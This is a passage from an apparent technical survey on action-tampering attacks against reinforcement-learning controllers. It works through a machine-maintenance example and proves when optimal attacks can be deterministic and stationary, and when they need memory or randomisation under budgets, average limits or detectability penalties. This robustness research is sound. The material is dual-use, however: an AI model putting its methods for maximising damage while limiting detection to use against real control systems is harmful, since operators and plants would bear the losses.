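| Maintains only when normal | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Maintains only when degraded | 15.8 | 3 | 12 |
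| Never maintains | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With executed-action reward, the attacker brings every controller down to the same value, 12. With intended-action reward, the controllers that do well stop paying for maintenance the machine never gets.

Both results follow from a more general condition. Suppose the attacker's reward can be written as $f(s,a) + g(s,\bar a)$, where $a$ is the intended action and $\bar a$ the executed one. Without a per-step limit, the attacker's choice of $\bar a$ affects only $g$ and the next state, so the attacker can ignore $a$. If $f$ is also the same for every $a$, the attacker's problem doesn't depend on the controller's policy either. Executed-action reward meets both requirements, and intended-action reward meets only the first.

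With a per-step limit on tampering, the attacker's choice again depends on the controller's intended action, because that action determines which substitutes are allowed. The attacker's reward is still the negative of the controller's, so the problem remains zero-sum.

A penalty for each altered order has a similar effect, because it depends on whether $a$ and $\bar a$ are equal and so can't be split into one part that depends on $a$ and another that depends on $\bar a$. Suppose the machine's controller orders maintenance with probability 0.9 in either state, and the attacker loses $c$ for each alteration. With executed-action reward, replacing a maintenance order with a skip gives the controller 1 unit now but loses it 1.8 later, so the attacker gains 0.8 before the penalty. With $c = 0.5$, the attacker still gains by replacing every maintenance order, so it sends "skip" whatever the controller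 has ordered. With $c = 1$, the penalty exceeds the gain, so the attacker passes on each order unchanged and has to look at the order to know what to send.

With intended-action reward, the controller does not get the extra unit, so the attacker gains the full 1.8 and would still replace every maintenance order at $c = 1$. The choice of convention therefore affects whether an attack takes place, as well as how much harm it does.

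### A best response, not a solution of the game

Tessler and colleagues define the value of a zero-sum game as the highest payoff the controller can guarantee itself when it chooses its policy first and the adversary replies. Under suitable conditions, this equals the lowest payoff to which the adversary can limit the controller when the adversary commits first. A pair of policies that attains this value is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its policy alone.

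In the attack MDP, only the attacker optimises. Its optimal attack is a best response (McMahan and colleagues also use this term) to the controller's fixed policy. The zero-sum reward means that the two sides' interests are opposed, but it does not let the controller act on its own.

In the machine example with intended-action reward, "always skip" is the best response to a controller that always maintains, and the controller earns 2. This pair is not an equilibrium, because a controller that expected the attack could stop ordering maintenance and earn 12. Neither side could then improve further, because the attacker would still want a degraded machine and the controller would only reduce its reward by ordering maintenance again.

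The value of the attack MDP is the return that one fixed controller is guaranteed against any attacker with the same access. Another controller might do better under attack. For any policy, this guarantee is at most the value of the game in which the controller can also choose its policy. If reward depends on the executed action and the attacker has no per-step limit, the guarantee equals the value of that game, because the attacker can reduce every controller to the same value.

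### Attackers with other aims

The attack MDP does not require the two sides' interests to be opposed. A cost per alteration already breaks the zero-sum property, because the attacker pays it and the controller does not receive it. Russo and Proutiere also use a reward of this kind. To make an attack harder to detect, they subtract a penalty proportional to

$$\ln \frac{P(s' \mid s, \bar a)}{P(s' \mid s, a)},$$

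which is large when the next state is much more likely under the executed action than under the intended one. The attacker gives up some damage in return for a lower chance of discovery, but the controller gets nothing from the penalty itself. Since the penalty compares $a$ with $\bar a$, the attacker once again has to take the controller's order into account.

Some attackers are not trying to harm the controller at all. McMahan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the system to follow a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and earns 1 for each match:

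$$\bar r(s,a,\bar a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \bar a = \pi^\dagger(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Without a per-step limit, the attacker sends the target action at every step and earns $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Suppose the target is "always maintain" and the controller never maintains. With executed-action reward, the attack raises the controller's value from the normal state from 12 to 20, so both sides gain. If the target is "always skip" and the controller always maintains, the attacker again earns 10, but the controller's value falls from 20 to 12. The two sides' values add up to 30 in the first case and 22 in the second, so the game is not even constant-sum.

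McMahan and colleagues describe this attacker as wanting the victim to choose the target actions, but in their model of an action attack, only the altered action has to match the target. An attacker that cares about the controller's own choices has a harder task, because it can influence them only through the state. Suppose a contractor earns one unit for each maintenance order and can block the work. The machine's controller orders maintenance only when the machine is degraded. Starting from normal, an honest contractor gets an order on every second step, worth $0.9/(1-0.81) = 4.7$. If the contractor blocks the work, the machine stays degraded and the contractor gets an order on every step after the first, worth 9.

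The plant pays for each order whether or not the work takes place, so its value falls from 15.8 to 3. It loses 12.8 while the contractor gains 4.3, a third as much. For each extra step the machine is degraded, the plant pays the contractor one unit and loses another two in output that nobody receives.

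## Why is a stationary Markov attack enough?

In a finite attack MDP, an attacker cannot raise its expected total reward by basing its tampering on more than the current state and the controller's current order. It gains nothing by counting its past alterations, waiting for a particular step, or tossing coins so that its behaviour follows no pattern. Russo and Proutiere state this without proof, as a consequence of treating the attacker's problem as an MDP. The proof comes from the general theory of MDPs.

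### The theorem

Suppose that the sets $S$ and $A$ are finite, the attacker's reward $\bar r(s,a,\bar a)$ is bounded, and its discount factor $\bar\gamma$ is below 1. Then some deterministic stationary attack policy $\phi^*$ satisfies

$$\bar V^{\phi^*}(s,a) \;\ge\; \bar V^{\psi}(s,a)$$

for every pair $(s,a)$ and every attack $\psi$, including attacks that use the whole history and act at random. Here $\bar V^{\psi}(s,a)$ is the attacker's expected sum of discounted rewards when its first pair is $(s,a)$.

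The same $\phi^*$ is best from every starting pair, so it is also best on average over them. This matters because the attacker cannot choose its first pair.

In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell set out the underlying decision problem for finitely many states and actions. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* credits the theorem to a paper he published in 1965, and the course notes *Introduction and Basics of Markov Decision Process* refer readers to chapter 6 of Puterman's 1994 textbook. Feinberg and Shwartz point out in *Introduction* that authors disagree on whether "stationary" implies that a policy is deterministic. So when Russo and Proutiere write that the attacker needs only stationary Markov policies, they leave open whether it may have to randomise. The theorem shows that a deterministic attack is enough.

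Suppose the machine's controller always orders maintenance, the reward depends on the executed action, and both sides use a discount factor of 0.9. The attacker then has four deterministic stationary attacks.

| Attack | Attacker's value from normal | Attacker's value from degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Never tamper | −20 | −18 |
| Send "skip" only when the machine is normal | −15.8 | −14.2 |
| Send "skip" only when the machine is degraded | −20 | −10 |
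| Always send "skip" | −12 | −10 |

"Always skip" is at least as good as the other attacks in both columns. Sending "skip" only to a degraded machine does equally well if the machine starts degraded, but does no harm if the machine starts normal, because it then never becomes degraded.

The theorem also implies that none of the many attacks outside the table beats −12 and −10. Before its tenth decision, the attacker may have sent any of $2^9 = 512$ sequences of actions. Over its first ten decisions from a given start, it can face $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 1{,}023$ different histories. It has two actions to choose from after each history, so there are $2^{1023}$ deterministic ways to act in those ten steps alone.

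*Markov Decision Problems* gives an informal reason why an attack doesn't need to depend on history. Suppose two histories end in the same pair, but an attack continues differently after each. Future rewards and transitions depend only on the pair, so either continuation is available after either history. If one yields more reward, the attacker can use it after both histories and lose nothing. If they yield the same, the attacker can choose either one and use it after both. Repeating this for all histories leaves an attack that always does the same thing in the same pair. Wu (2023) makes the point more briefly in lecture slides, saying that a policy needs no memory when the system has none.

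The informal argument doesn't deal with the infinite number of histories, or with the fact that each replacement changes the attack that the next one has to improve. A full proof can first replace an attack that depends on the past with one that depends only on the pair and the time, and then show that neither the time nor randomness is needed.

### Matching an attack that has a memory

*A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) proves that a rule using only the current state and the time can reproduce the behaviour, at each step, of any rule that uses the whole past. The result holds for finite MDPs, so it applies to the attack MDP with the pair $x = (s,a)$ as the state.

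Let $\psi$ be any attack and fix the first pair $x_0$. Define a Markov attack $\phi$, which may change from step to step, by

$$\phi_t(\bar a \mid x) = \Pr\nolimits^{\psi}(\bar a_t = \bar a \mid x_t = x,\; x_0).$$

Many histories may lead to the pair $x$ at time $t$, and $\psi$ may act differently after each. The new attack $\phi$ averages $\psi$'s action probabilities over these histories, weighted by how likely each history is. If this average gives "skip" probability 0.3, then $\phi$ sends "skip" with probability 0.3 whenever the pair at time $t$ is $x$. If the pair is never $x$ at that time under $\psi$, $\phi$ can send any action available to it.

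The claim is that the probability of the triple $(s, a, \bar a)$ at each time is the same under $\phi$ as under $\psi$. At time 0, both attacks face $x_0$ and act with the same probabilities, so the claim is true. Suppose that it is true at time $t$. The probability of each pair at the next step is

$$\Pr(x_{t+1} = x') = \sum_{x,\,\bar a} \Pr(x_t = x,\, \bar a_t = \bar a)\; P^{\pi}(x' \mid x, \bar a).$$

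Both factors on the right are the same for the two attacks, the first by assumption and the second because the transition law does not depend on the attack. The two attacks therefore reach each pair with the same probability at time $t+1$. They also send each action in that pair with the same probability, by the definition of $\phi$, so the claim holds at time $t+1$. Mansour's lecture notes *Markovian Policy* (1999) present the same induction for discounted problems.

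Equal probabilities imply equal values, because a bounded reward and a discount factor below 1 allow the expectation to go inside the sum:

$$\bar V^{\psi}(x_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \bar\gamma^t \sum_{x,\,\bar a} \Pr\nolimits^{\psi}(x_t = x,\, \bar a_t = \bar a)\; \bar r(x, \bar a).$$

The attack enters this formula only through the probabilities that $\phi$ reproduces.

Suppose an attacker of the machine tosses a coin at step 0 to decide whether to replace the maintenance order with "skip". The attacker lets the order through at step 1, repeats the step 0 choice at step 2, and never tampers again. This requires memory because a machine that starts normal is normal again at step 2 however the coin fell, so the attacker can't infer the earlier choice from the machine's condition. In the matching Markov attack, the attacker tosses a second coin at step 2 instead of remembering the first result.

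The original attack makes two alterations or none, so the controller's total is 18.55 or 20. The Markov version can also make exactly one, so the total is 18.55, 19.20, 19.35 or 20, with a probability of a quarter each. The average is 19.28 under both attacks. By Derman and Strauch's result, the Markov version preserves the probabilities of what happens at each step, and therefore the expected total, but not how the steps depend on one another. It is therefore enough for an attacker that cares only about the average.

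The match also holds only for one starting pair at a time. Suppose an attacker always lets the first maintenance order through. After that, it sends "skip" at every step if the machine was normal at the start, and never tampers if the machine was degraded. The machine is normal after the first step in both cases, but the attacker then acts differently depending on the start. No single Markov attack can therefore reproduce its behaviour from both starts, although a matching one exists for each start separately.

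Szepesvári's *The Fundamental Theorem* gives the same warning for a stronger form of the match, in which the policy doesn't depend on the time step either. The lecture notes define the occupancy measure as the discounted probability of each state and action, summed over all steps. They show that, for a given starting state, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as the original policy. For the attacker with the coin, the discounted number of skips sent to a normal machine is $0.5 + 0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.905$, and the discounted number of steps on which the machine is normal is 9.1855. An attacker who replaces a normal machine's maintenance orders with probability $0.905/9.1855$, or about 9.9%, and leaves a degraded machine alone gets the same expected total without using the history or the time step. This attack still randomises, and the percentage depends on the starting state.

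### The Bellman equation and its fixed point

The remaining step has to produce one deterministic rule that is best from everywhere. It starts from the Bellman equation of the attack MDP:

$$\bar V(s,a) = \max_{\bar a}\Big[\,\bar r(s,a,\bar a) + \bar\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \bar a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \bar V(s',a')\Big].$$

The inner sums average over the system's next state and the controller's next order, neither of which the attacker controls directly.

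Does the equation have a solution? Write $T$ for the operation on the right-hand side, which takes any guess $W$ at the attacker's values and returns a new guess $TW$. This is the Bellman operator, and it brings different guesses closer together. Let $\lVert W - U \rVert$ be the largest difference between two guesses $W$ and $U$ over all pairs. For a given pair and a given $\bar a$, the expressions in square brackets differ by at most $\bar\gamma \lVert W - U\rVert$, because the rewards cancel and an average of differences can't exceed the largest of them. The maxima of two lists never differ by more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. Hence

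$$\lVert TW - TU \rVert \le \bar\gamma\, \lVert W - U \rVert.$$

For the machine, the guesses $(0, 0)$ and $(-10, -10)$ for the normal and degraded states are 10 apart. Applying $T$ once gives $(-2, 0)$ and $(-11, -9)$, which are 9 apart.

A contraction is an operation that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeatedly applying a contraction leads to the same limit from any first guess, and the contraction leaves that limit unchanged. The Bellman operator is a contraction, so the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, $\bar V^*$.

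Let $\phi^*(s,a)$ be an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation with $\bar V^*$ on the right-hand side, with any fixed choice if several actions tie. This policy is called greedy for $\bar V^*$. It is deterministic and stationary by construction, and it remains to show that no attack does better.

Under any attack $\psi$ and after any history $h_t$,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\psi}\big[\,\bar r(x_t, \bar a_t) + \bar\gamma\, \bar V^*(x_{t+1}) \,\big|\, h_t\big] \;\le\; \bar V^*(x_t).$$

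The right-hand side is the maximum value of the attacker's options in the pair $x_t$. The left-hand side is the average of their values, weighted by the probabilities with which $\psi$ uses them, so it can't exceed the maximum. Randomising therefore doesn't help. Memory doesn't help either, because the history affects only the weights.

Multiply the inequality by $\bar\gamma^t$, take expectations and add up the first $n$ steps. The values in the middle cancel, leaving

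$$\mathbb{E}^{\psi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \bar\gamma^t\, \bar r(x_t, \bar a_t)\Big] \;\le\; \bar V^*(x_0) - \bar\gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}^{\psi}\big[\bar V^*(x_n)\big].$$

Since $\bar V^*$ is bounded and $\bar\gamma$ is below 1, the last term goes to zero as $n$ grows, so no attack from $x_0$ is worth more than $\bar V^*(x_0)$. The greedy attack $\phi^*$ always takes a maximising action, so in its case each inequality is an equality and it is worth exactly $\bar V^*(x_0)$. The same $\phi^*$ works for every $x_0$, which proves the theorem.

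This last argument covers attacks with a memory directly, and *Markov Decision Problems* uses it to prove the theorem without Derman and Strauch's result. Szepesvári's proof, by contrast, uses a match. It first finds the best policy among those that use only the current state, then uses the occupancy measure to show that policies with a memory can do no better. The match is also useful outside the proof, because it describes what an attack does at each step and doesn't depend on any particular reward.

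The machine shows where the loss from a worse attack comes from. In either state, letting maintenance through costs the attacker 0.8 compared with sending "skip". From a normal machine, the value of any attack whatsoever is therefore

$$-12 - 0.8\,D,$$

where $D$ is the expected discounted number of steps on which the machine receives maintenance. An attacker who never tampers has $D = 10$ and gets $-20$. The attacker with the coin has $D = 10 - 0.905 = 9.095$ and gets $-19.28$, as before. A cleverer schedule of pauses, bluffs and coin tosses changes $D$ but can't make it negative, and "always skip" already brings it to zero.

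Randomising is harmless if the attacker chooses only among tied actions. *Markov Decision Problems* states that a stationary policy is optimal from every state if and only if it attains the maximum in the Bellman equation in every state. Suppose that the machine's attacker pays 0.8 for each alteration. Each forced skip then costs as much as the maintenance it replaces, so every attack on the controller that always maintains is worth $-12 - 0.8 \times 10 = -20$ from a normal machine. The theorem still holds, but a deterministic stationary attack is then only one of many optimal attacks.

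### Value iteration on the machine

Value iteration calculates the attacker's value by applying the Bellman operator repeatedly. With executed-action reward and no per-step limit, this value does not depend on the controller's order, so value iteration needs only one number for each state of the machine and runs identically for every controller. The first guess is zero for both states.

| Round | Normal: maintain | Normal: skip | Degraded: maintain | Degraded: skip | New values (normal, degraded) |
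|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −1 | (−2, 0) |
| 2 | −3.8 | −3 | −1.8 | −1 | (−3, −1) |
| 3 | −4.7 | −3.9 | −2.7 | −1.9 | (−3.9, −1.9) |
| 4 | −5.51 | −4.71 | −3.51 | −2.71 | (−4.71, −2.71) |
| Limit | −12.8 | −12 | −10.8 | −10 | (−12, −10) |

Each entry is the attacker's immediate reward plus 0.9 times the previous round's value for the next state. In round 2, for example, sending "skip" to a normal machine gives $-3 + 0.9 \times 0 = -3$, because the previous value of a degraded machine was 0. Each state's new value is the larger of its two entries.

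The method's first round gives no weight to the future, so its short-sighted solution is to send "maintain" in both states. If the controller always orders maintenance, this means not tampering.

From the second round on, the method selects "skip" in both states. After the first round, a degraded machine is worth 2 more to the attacker than a normal one. This difference stays the same in every later round, so "skip" remains better by 0.8.

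The values take much longer to settle than the attack they imply. After round $k$, both are still $10 \times 0.9^{k-1}$ above their limits. They reach $(-8.13, -6.13)$ after 10 rounds and $(-11.94, -9.94)$ after 50. By Szepesvári's general bound, the error after $k$ rounds is at most $\bar\gamma^k$ times the error of the first guess. That is $12 \times 0.9^k$ here, so the actual error is only slightly below the bound. Two rounds are enough to find a good attack on this machine, but an engineer who wants to know the damage has to run more.

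After $k$ rounds, the method's values are the most the attacker can achieve in a run of exactly $k$ steps. With one step left, the attacker should send "maintain", and with two or more left it should send "skip". A run with a known end can thus require a Markov attack that depends on the time. The theorem guarantees a stationary attack only because the run is discounted and has no end, so the attacker faces the same remaining problem whenever it returns to a given state.

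### Any bounded reward will do

The proof doesn't use the fact that the attacker's reward is minus the controller's. The induction doesn't involve rewards, and the Bellman argument needs only that the expected reward at each step is a bounded function of $s$, $a$ and $\bar a$. In their corresponding result, McMahan and colleagues also let the attacker have its own reward function, and they show that an optimal deterministic stationary policy in the attacker's MDP is an optimal attack.

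The theorem still applies with intended-action reward, but value iteration behaves quite differently on the machine. Against a controller that always maintains, the attacker's immediate reward is $-2$ in the normal state and 0 in the degraded state, whatever it sends. The first round therefore gives values of $(-2, 0)$, with the actions tied. The second round gives $(-2, 0)$ again, since the attacker can now aim for the degraded state, which is worth 0. The values are exact after one round, but value iteration needs the second round to select "skip".

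The theorem also covers a contractor who earns one unit for each maintenance order and can block the work, even though its interests are only partly opposed to the plant's. If the controller orders maintenance only when the machine is degraded, a contractor who always blocks the work earns 9 when the machine starts out normal. No other scheme, such as doing the work occasionally, can earn more, because the contractor earns nothing at step 0 and at most one unit at each later step.

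Rewards that depend on the next state, or that include random noise, also fit. The attacker maximises an expectation, so it can replace such a reward with its average given $s$, $a$ and $\bar a$. Russo and Proutiere do this for their warehouse, where the day's reward depends on the next day's stock. It also works for their penalty on detectable attacks. Averaged over the next state, the penalty becomes

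$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \bar a)\, \ln \frac{P(s' \mid s, \bar a)}{P(s' \mid s, a)},$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the executed action does and what the intended action would have done. It depends only on the pair and the executed action, so a deterministic stationary attack is again optimal if the attacker merely pays the penalty as part of its reward. A fixed ceiling on detectability over the whole run is a different problem, and the theorem does not cover it.

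The rewards must be bounded, and in the machine example they may not be. Maintenance never leaves the machine degraded, so replacing "maintain" with "skip" leads to a state that is impossible under the intended action. The denominator is then zero and the penalty is infinite. An attacker can keep the reward bounded by ruling out such replacements in advance. Russo and Proutiere likewise restrict the available actions in their warehouse tests to keep their measure of detectability finite.

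The proof needs the MDP structure. The induction multiplies by a transition probability $P^{\pi}(x' \mid x, \bar a)$ that is the same after every history, and the Bellman argument assigns each pair $x$ a single value $\bar V^*(x)$, however the attacker reached it. If the controller's next order depended on events that the pair leaves out, both steps would fail, even with a zero-sum reward. The controller must also stay fixed, because against a second player who moves at the same time, the attacker's best policy may have to be random.

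### Per-step limits

A per-step limit replaces the set $A$ in the maximum with the smaller set $\bar A(s,a)$ of actions that the attacker can send for the pair $(s,a)$. The contraction argument does not depend on the number of options, so it still holds as long as every pair has at least one permitted action. This is true of any limit that always allows the attacker to leave the order unchanged.

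The matching argument also holds when some actions are forbidden. If $\psi$ never sends a forbidden action in the pair $(s,a)$, whatever the history, then averaging over those histories gives that action probability zero, so the matched attack never sends it there either. Derman and Strauch, like *Markov Decision Problems*, allow the set of decisions to vary from state to state, so their results already cover such limits.

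Russo and Proutiere therefore conclude that the best attack within their distance limit $\varepsilon$ is deterministic, stationary and Markov. Their definition of a limited attack contains a small slip. It requires the support of the attack policy, meaning the set of actions it sends with positive probability, to equal the permitted set. Read literally, this would force the attacker to use every permitted action some of the time, which would exclude a deterministic attack wherever more than one action is permitted. Their optimisation problem requires only that the support lie inside the permitted set, which is the condition the theorem needs.

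Suppose that an engineer watches the machine whenever it is degraded, so the attacker can tamper only while it is normal. With executed-action reward and a controller that always maintains, the Bellman equation becomes

$$\bar V(\text{normal}) = \max\big[-2 + 0.9\,\bar V(\text{normal}),\; -3 + 0.9\,\bar V(\text{degraded})\big],$$

$$\bar V(\text{degraded}) = 0 + 0.9\,\bar V(\text{normal}).$$

If the attacker sends "skip" whenever it can, substituting the second equation into the first gives $\bar V(\text{normal}) = -3/0.19 = -15.8$, and $\bar V(\text{degraded}) = -14.2$. Letting the order through in the normal state would give $-2 + 0.9 \times (-15.8) = -16.2$, so the attack satisfies the Bellman equation and is optimal. The limit reduces the controller's loss by 3.8 units compared with an unrestricted attack. The attack depends only on the machine's condition, but because the machine now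 alternates between normal and degraded, the tampering alternates too and could look as if it depended on the step count.

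## When does the attacker need memory or randomness?

The theorem still holds under a per-step limit because the attacker can check that limit from the current pair. Under a limit on the whole attack, whether the attacker may alter another order depends on what it does at other steps, which the pair doesn't record. The theorem can also fail if the run has a known end, if the controller remembers or learns, or if the attacker can't see the full state. In most of these cases, the attacker can fix the problem by adding the missing information to the model's state.

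### A limit on average tampering

Suppose an attacker wants to alter at most half of the controller's orders, counting later orders for less, as it does with rewards. It can measure its tampering by the discounted share of altered steps:

$$c(\phi) = (1-\bar\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}^{\phi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \bar\gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{\bar a_t \ne a_t\}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 on steps where the attacker alters the order and 0 on all others. The factor $1-\bar\gamma$ scales the sum so that an attacker who alters every order has a share of 1.

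An MDP with an upper limit on a second sum of this kind is called a constrained MDP. The standard reference is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) restates the book's result that the best policy may need to be randomized.

The maintenance example shows why. The controller always orders maintenance, the machine starts normal, the reward depends on the intended action, and both discount factors are 0.9. Each deleted order lowers the controller's reward by 2 one step later, so the controller's value under an attack with share $c$ is exactly $20 - 18c$.

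| Attack | Share of altered steps | Controller's value |
|---|---|---|
| Never tamper | 0 | 20 |
| Tamper only when degraded | 0 | 20 |
| Tamper only when normal | 0.526 | 10.5 |
| Always tamper | 1 | 2 |
| Tamper with probability 1/2 at every step | 0.5 | 11 |

The first four rows are the deterministic stationary attacks. The mildest harmful one alters every second order, starting with the first, and has a share of $1/1.9 = 0.526$. A limit of 0.5 rules it out, so an attacker who doesn't randomise leaves the controller with 20. Tossing a fair coin at every step lowers the value to 11, and by the formula $20 - 18c$, no attack within the limit can lower it further.

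With a limit on the share of altered steps, the attacker still doesn't need memory, but it may need randomness. For a given start, it can match any attack's occupancy measure with a randomised stationary attack, which then has the same value and alters the same share of steps. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) uses this fact for much more general state spaces. The theorem's proof that a deterministic attack is enough no longer works, because choosing the action with the highest value in each pair may produce an attack that exceeds the limit.

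The attacker can find the best randomised attack by linear programming. Write $x = (s,a)$ for a pair and $q(x,\bar a)$ for the discounted share of steps on which the attacker meets $x$ and sends $\bar a$. The attacker maximises $\sum_{x,\bar a} q(x,\bar a)\,\bar r(x,\bar a)$ over non-negative $q$, subject to

$$\sum_{\bar a} q(x',\bar a) = (1-\bar\gamma)\,p_0(x') + \bar\gamma \sum_{x,\bar a} P^{\pi}(x' \mid x,\bar a)\, q(x,\bar a) \quad \text{for every } x',$$

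$$\sum_{x}\sum_{\bar a \ne a} q(x,\bar a) \le 0.5.$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of the first pair. The first condition makes the shares consistent with the system's dynamics, and the second is the limit on tampering. The attack then sends $\bar a$ in pair $x$ with probability $q(x,\bar a)/\sum_{b} q(x,b)$.

Without the limit, some corner of the set of possible $q$ is optimal, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic attack. The limit cuts off some corners and creates new ones between two deterministic attacks. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with $M$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. An attacker with one limit therefore needs to randomise in only one pair. In the machine example, it can delete an order with probability 10/11 when the machine is normal and never when it is degraded. Its share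 is again 0.5 and the controller's value 11.

Unlike the attacks in the original theorem, this attack may not be optimal from a different starting state. If the machine starts degraded, the same rule uses a share of only 0.45 and leaves the controller with 9.9, although another attack within the limit could reduce this to 9.

Replacing the limit with a penalty for each alteration does not let the attacker avoid randomizing. Deleting an order causes the controller a discounted loss of 1.8, so a deterministic attacker deletes every order if the penalty is below 1.8 and none if it is above. At exactly 1.8 all attacks tie, and the penalty does not show which of them respects the limit.

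Russo and Proutiere find the same need for randomisation when the limit applies to an attack's statistical detectability.

### Schedules instead of coins

An attacker that can keep track of time often doesn't need randomness. Suppose it deletes the orders at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. This is the forbidden attack from the table, started one step later. The delay reduces its share to 0.474, which is within the limit, and the controller's value is 11.47. Deleting only the orders at steps 0 to 5 and step 11 lowers the value to 11.001. The attacker can close the remaining gap with further deletions at chosen later steps. Such schedules are deterministic but not stationary, since the attacker treats the same pair differently at different times.

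The attacker can reach the optimum exactly with a finite number of deletions and a single coin toss. It deletes the orders at steps 0 to 5, deletes the order at step 6 with probability 0.59, and then stops. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) proves that an optimal policy of this form exists if any policy satisfies the constraints. The policy may randomise at first, using at most as many extra actions as there are constraints, but from some step onward it is stationary and deterministic, whereas a randomised stationary policy may go on tossing coins forever. The result also covers problems in which the reward and the constraint have different discount factors. An attacker may need this if it values early damage but considers a late alteration as risky as an early one. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010)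 improves an algorithm for finding policies that eventually become stationary and deterministic.

All these attacks keep to the limit only on average. An attacker could toss one coin at the start and then delete either every order or none. Its expected share would be 0.5 and the controller's expected value 11, but in half of all runs it would delete every order. This may suit someone who attacks a large fleet of machines and cares about the total, but it is useless to an attacker who will run out of some resource.

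### A fixed budget

Suppose the attacker needs a stolen one-time code for each alteration and has only one. It should use the code on the first order. The controller then earns 2 at step 0, earns 0 at step 1 because the machine is degraded, and has a normal machine from step 2 on, so its value is $2 + 0 + 0.81 \times 20 = 18.2$. Waiting would do less harm because a deletion at step $t$ lowers the controller's value by $1.8 \times 0.9^t$.

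The attacker meets the pair (normal, maintain) at step 0 and again at step 2, but it should send "skip" the first time and "maintain" the second. No stationary attack can do this, even a randomised one. If such an attack deletes the maintenance order for a normal machine with any positive probability, it will eventually try to do so twice.

The repair is to add the number $k$ of unused codes to the state:

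$$\bar V(s,a,k) = \max_{\bar a}\Big[\,\bar r(s,a,\bar a) + \bar\gamma \sum_{s',a'} P^{\pi}(s',a' \mid s,a,\bar a)\,\bar V(s',a',k')\Big].$$

Here $k' = k$ if the attacker leaves the order unchanged and $k' = k-1$ if it alters it. When $k = 0$, the attacker must choose $\bar a = a$. The budget is a per-step limit in this larger MDP, so the theorem applies again and a deterministic stationary attack on the triples $(s,a,k)$ is optimal. With $B$ codes, the attacker deletes the first $B$ orders and the controller's value is $2 + 18 \times 0.9^B$, which is 16.6 for two codes and 8.3 for ten.

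A clock could replace the counter here, because the attacker knows that the first order will be for maintenance. If the controller orders maintenance with probability 0.9, a clock is not enough. The machine may be degraded at step 1 because the attacker used its code or because the controller ordered a skip. An attacker who knows only the time and the current pair can't tell these cases apart, so it can't safely tamper in both steps. Its best plan is to tamper at step 0 if it can and never afterwards, which does $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$ units of harm on average. An attacker who counts can wait for the first maintenance order and does 1.78 units of harm.

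McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study budgets that a policy must never exceed. They show that a policy that ignores the costs so far can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. Such a policy must either be too cautious or risk exceeding the budget. As with the codes, the fix is to include the accumulated cost in the state.

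They also show that the attacker doesn't need to randomise under such a budget. Any randomised policy that never exceeds the budget can be made deterministic by replacing each random choice with the most valuable of the actions it might have picked. All of those actions kept within the budget, so the new policy does too, and it earns at least as much reward. This argument fails for a limit on the average, because a random choice may then include an action that exceeds the limit as long as the other possible actions balance it. An attacker under an average limit may therefore need to randomise, but it doesn't need memory. Memory may be needed under a fixed budget.

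Counting codes adds few states, since a budget of $B$ multiplies the number of states by at most $B+1$. The number of states can become unmanageable if alterations use different amounts of the budget. For example, an attacker who biases a drone's commands might have a limit on the total size of the biases. If every step offers a choice between no bias and one of a new size, the number of possible totals can double with each step. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, in which somebody chooses the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Each step of the attack is an item, with the harm as its value and the amount of budget the alteration uses as its weight.

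The exact method took about a minute on a problem of this type with only 15 steps. Rounding each cost down to a multiple of a coarser unit keeps the number of possible totals small, and this approximation solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds. The resulting policy is at least as good as the best exact one but may exceed the budget, by up to 10% in this test. An attacker who must stay within the budget can run the same method with a smaller one, though the attack may then do less harm.

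### Runs with a known end

In a finite run with executed-action reward, the attacker should let the last maintenance order through, as in the value-iteration example. In a run of three steps, this lowers the controller's value to 3.9. The best deterministic stationary attack deletes all three orders and leaves it at 4.71.

In a finite run, the state has to include the number of steps left, which multiplies the number of states by the length of the run. The attacker can then work backwards from the last step, as McMahan and colleagues do to compute the attacker's best reply. A limit on average tampering again brings in randomisation. *Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria* (2014) proves, under certain conditions, corresponding results for systems that can change state at any moment. An optimal policy can be deterministic without constraints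 and randomised with them, and in both cases it may depend on the time.

The attacker needs to track the time step only if the time left affects the rewards it can expect. If the run has a 10% chance of ending after each step, however long it has lasted, the time left has the same distribution at every step. Undiscounted rewards in such a run have the same expected total as rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step in an endless run, so a stationary attack is enough.

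Endless runs without discounting can cause a different problem. Suppose a single deleted order breaks the machine for good, and the attacker wants it to be broken for an expected long-run share of at most half the time. A stationary attack that deletes orders with any positive probability will eventually break the machine, so its long-run share is 1. The attacker has to toss a coin to decide whether to delete the first order, then let every later order through. With a discount factor of 0.9, the time before the breakdown still counts, and deleting each order with probability 1/9 meets the limit exactly. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* shows that, for average rewards, an optimal constrained policy is in general both randomised and nonstationary, and derives conditions under which a stationary policy is enough.

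### Controllers with a memory

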